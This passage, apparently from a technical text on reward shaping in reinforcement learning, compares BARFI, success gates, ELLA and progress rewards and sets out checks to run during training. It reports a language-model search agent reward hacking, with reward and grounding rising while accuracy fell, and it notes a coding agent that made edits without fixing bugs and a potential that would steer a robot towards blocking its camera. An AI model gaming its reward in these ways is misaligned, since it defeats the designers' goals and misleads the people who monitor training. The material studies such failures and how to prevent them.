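BARFI, the method of Gupta and colleagues, weights the task reward and the shaping reward separately in each state, and also learns an additional reward and the discount factor. It calculates the effect of these settings differently, using the fact that the policy gradient on the learned reward is zero once training has converged. A small change in the reward function changes the policy at which the gradient is zero, and BARFI calculates by how much. It then changes the reward function in the direction that raises the task return.

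The exact calculation would require inverting a very large matrix, so BARFI uses an approximation whose computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The method assumes that the policy converges for each reward function.

The table shows the average performance in cart-pole, where the maximum is 500, and in mountain car, where the best scores were 0.99.

| Shaping reward | BARFI | Simple sum | Potential difference |
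|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, copies a good policy | 487.2 | 498.9 | 8.98 |
| Cart-pole, copies a bad policy | 475.5 | 9.04 | 500 |
| Mountain car, copies a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mountain car, rewards speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI performed slightly worse than simply summing the rewards when the shaping reward was good, but far better when the shaping reward was bad. In a grid world with a bonus of 50 for entering the centre and a reward of 100 at the goal, BARFI learned to penalise the centre, which stopped the agent from circling there.

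The 1999 theorem does not cover the cart-pole results in the last column, so they are weaker evidence against potential-based shaping than they appear. The potentials depended on the action, and the agent did not add them back when choosing actions. As in the corridor example, this penalized whichever action the designer recommended, so good advice acted as bad advice and vice versa.

Gupta and colleagues also tested BARFI on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated robot learns to run with a penalty for effort. When they quadrupled the penalty, only BARFI and a more memory-intensive variant made progress. BARFI still needs differences in task return to learn from, so it has the same weakness as BiPaRS when the agent never succeeds.

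### Paying intermediate rewards only for success

A success gate multiplies the intermediate rewards by a measure of success, so the agent receives none of them if it fails. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes using one after a simpler reward had failed. The book is one practitioner's record and is also the source of the earlier example of a coding agent that made edits without fixing bugs.

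Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using a search tool. The main reward was F1, a score between 0 and 1 for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Verma added a grounding reward for using words from the retrieved text in the answer, and subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and invalid tool calls.

At first this worked. Around step 500, the model answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score was about 88%, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,300, its answers grew long enough to hit the length limit. Doubling the limit did not prevent another training collapse at step 1,416.

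Verma then changed the reward to

R = F1 + g(F1) · B, with g(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where B is the grounding reward minus the penalties. The gate g is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. If B is 0.4, a wrong answer used to earn 0.4 and now earns nothing. A perfect answer earns 1.29.

Verma says the gate stopped the reward hacking, but the evidence is less clear. In a later comparison, training with an additive reward and no gate gave worse results but did not collapse. Training on F1 alone did collapse, with the model making far too many searches. Two evaluations of the best gated model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

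When the answer is wrong, the formula removes the penalties along with the rewards, so the model is not penalised for repeating searches or making invalid calls. The formula can also favour a less accurate model. A model that is always right with B = 0 has an average reward of 1, while one that is right 90% of the time with B = 0.4, and otherwise completely wrong, has an average of 0.9 × 1.29 = 1.16. To avoid this, B must be small compared with the drop in accuracy the designer wants to prevent.

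The most serious limitation is that a gate does nothing for a model that almost never succeeds. All the intermediate rewards are then zero, and the sparse-reward problem returns. For tasks such as filling in web forms, Verma recommends dividing the rewards into three groups:

- Penalties for unsafe actions, invalid tool calls and loops always apply.
- Rewards for progress apply when a program has confirmed it, for example by checking that a field contains the right value.
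- Rewards for efficiency apply only after success or confirmed progress.

The gate on the last group can start out gradual and become strict once the agent succeeds regularly.

### Cancelling bonuses only after success

*ELLA* does nearly the opposite of a success gate by letting the agent keep its intermediate rewards only when it fails. It trains agents to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the blue box" in BabyAI, a set of simulated grid worlds. One classifier recognises when the agent has completed a simple instruction, such as "go to the red ball". Another learns which simple instructions are relevant to the main one, and at first treats all of them as relevant. After each success, the method keeps only those that the agent has completed in every successful attempt so far, which gradually removes the ones completed by chance.

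If the agent receives a one-time bonus λ at step t and succeeds after N steps, *ELLA* subtracts λ/γᴺ⁻ᵗ from the last reward, which cancels the bonus in the return. Cancelling bonuses after failures too would make every episode's return equal to its task return, as in PBIM. With complete returns, an agent that reached the ball and then failed would then learn no more, on average, than it would without bonuses. *ELLA* subtracts nothing after a failure, so reaching the ball still earns λ, and the policy gradient makes it more likely. *ELLA* reports that agents needed less training than with standard reinforcement learning or an earlier method of language-based shaping.

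The drawback is a weaker guarantee. Suppose there are three relevant instructions and each bonus is 0.1. A policy that completes all three but always fails the task can earn nearly 0.3. A policy that succeeds in 20% of episodes and otherwise earns no bonuses gets at most 0.2, so the policy that always fails has the higher return. This is harmless if training eventually produces a policy that succeeds reliably, but if even the best policy rarely succeeds, the bonuses can change which policy is best.

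### Rewarding progress towards success

A model's estimated chance of success can measure its progress. In 2024, Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding each of a language model's reasoning steps by the change in the estimated chance that the answer will be correct. Suppose the chance starts at 0.3, rises to 0.5 after a good step, falls to 0.1 after a mistake, and ends at 0 when the answer is wrong. The three rewards are +0.2, −0.4 and −0.1. A step that leaves the chance unchanged gets no reward, so padding an answer doesn't raise the total.

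These rewards are differences in a potential, and their effect depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. If the algorithm credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, the good first step gets −0.3, the same as any other first step in a failed answer to this problem. The potential is then only a baseline. If the algorithm credits each step with only its own reward, the good step gets +0.2 even though the answer failed. This provides new information, but the 1999 theorem no longer applies.

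Step-by-step credit rewards each step for how much it changes the estimated chance of a correct answer, so the result depends on which policy is assumed to finish the answer. If the current policy finishes it, the reward is just the advantage, which the policy gradient already uses. Setlur and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that a different policy would finish the answer correctly. If those estimates are exact, always choosing the step with the highest reward gives a policy at least as good as that other policy, though not necessarily the best possible one.

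For robots, a pretrained vision-language model could supply the potential by rating how close a camera image is to the finished task. Its ratings may be noisy, even for the same image, but the potential terms still cancel if the program stores each rating and uses it both when the robot enters a state and when it leaves. The usual conditions on the discount factor and the final potential must also hold.

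Under these conditions, the best policy stays the same even if the ratings are wrong, but the ratings won't necessarily help. If the task looks nearly finished in an image when the robot has only blocked the camera's view of the mess, a critic that starts from these ratings will at first steer the robot towards blocking the camera.

### Which methods keep the best policy

The table assumes that the agent maximises its complete return with a single discount factor.

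| Method | Is the best policy unchanged? |
|---|---|
| Changing potential | Yes, if each stored value is reused and the final one is zero |
| Advice as a potential, uncorrected | No |
| PIES | Yes, after the advice has faded out |
| PBIM and delayed deductions | Yes, if bonuses don't depend on later actions |
| BiPaRS and BARFI | Not guaranteed; they search for weights that raise task return |
| Success gate | No, unless the gated rewards are small enough |
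| *ELLA* | Yes, if the best policy always succeeds and bonuses are small |
| Progress reward, later rewards included | Yes, under the conditions for a changing potential |
| Progress reward, credited step by step | Not guaranteed |

A "yes" does not mean that training will find the best policy, as the key-and-door results show. Adapting PIES to a policy gradient adds another risk. By the time the advice has faded out, the policy may assign almost no probability to the actions it needs, and removing the advice does not make those actions likely again.

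### Checks during training

The most basic check is to record the task reward and each shaping reward separately. In Verma's search agent, the total reward looked good while accuracy was falling, and only a separate measurement on held-out questions revealed the drop. Verma recommends saving complete episodes with every reward component and the reward code version, to see which component the agent has learned to exploit. It also helps to test the reward before training on a few handwritten good, bad and nearly correct examples, because a bug in the reward can look just like a failure to learn.

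Profitable loops can often be found before training. The designer adds up the shaping rewards around each short loop, including the loop of standing still, and compares the result with the cost of delay. Forbes and colleagues did this for their key-and-door task. For an agent about to earn a reward of 1, waiting one step costs 1 − γ. If the agent has already visited its position n times, waiting there earns α/(n + 1). Waiting is therefore profitable as long as

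n + 1 < α/(1 − γ)

With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the agent never gains by waiting. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, it is 5, so the agent gains by waiting up to three steps at every new position. Consistent with this, the plain bonus hardly affected episode length in the first setting and added more than 20 steps in the second.

In larger tasks, the designer can't list every loop. They can instead write a few simple policies, such as one that does the task, one that stands still and one that repeats the most highly rewarded action, and compare their shaped returns. If the policy that does the task doesn't have the highest return, the reward needs to change.

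Finally, the designer should train another agent on the task reward alone, with the same amount of training, because comparing only agents with bonuses would not show whether a bonus was needed. In the key-and-door task at γ = 0.995, the agent without a bonus never learned, so some kind of help was necessary. In the cliff-walking task, the agent without a bonus learned fastest, so adding one was a mistake.

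The comparison needs enough test episodes, and ideally several training runs of each kind. Verma at first compared versions of the search agent on about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for a single score near 50%. One version scored 66.7% on trivia questions in one of these small tests and 55.6% in a later test with 500. If two models with accuracies near 25% are each tested on 500 different questions, the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points, just enough to detect a drop as large as the one from 26.8% to 19.9%. With 36 questions each, the margin would be about 20 points, and the drop could easily be missed.
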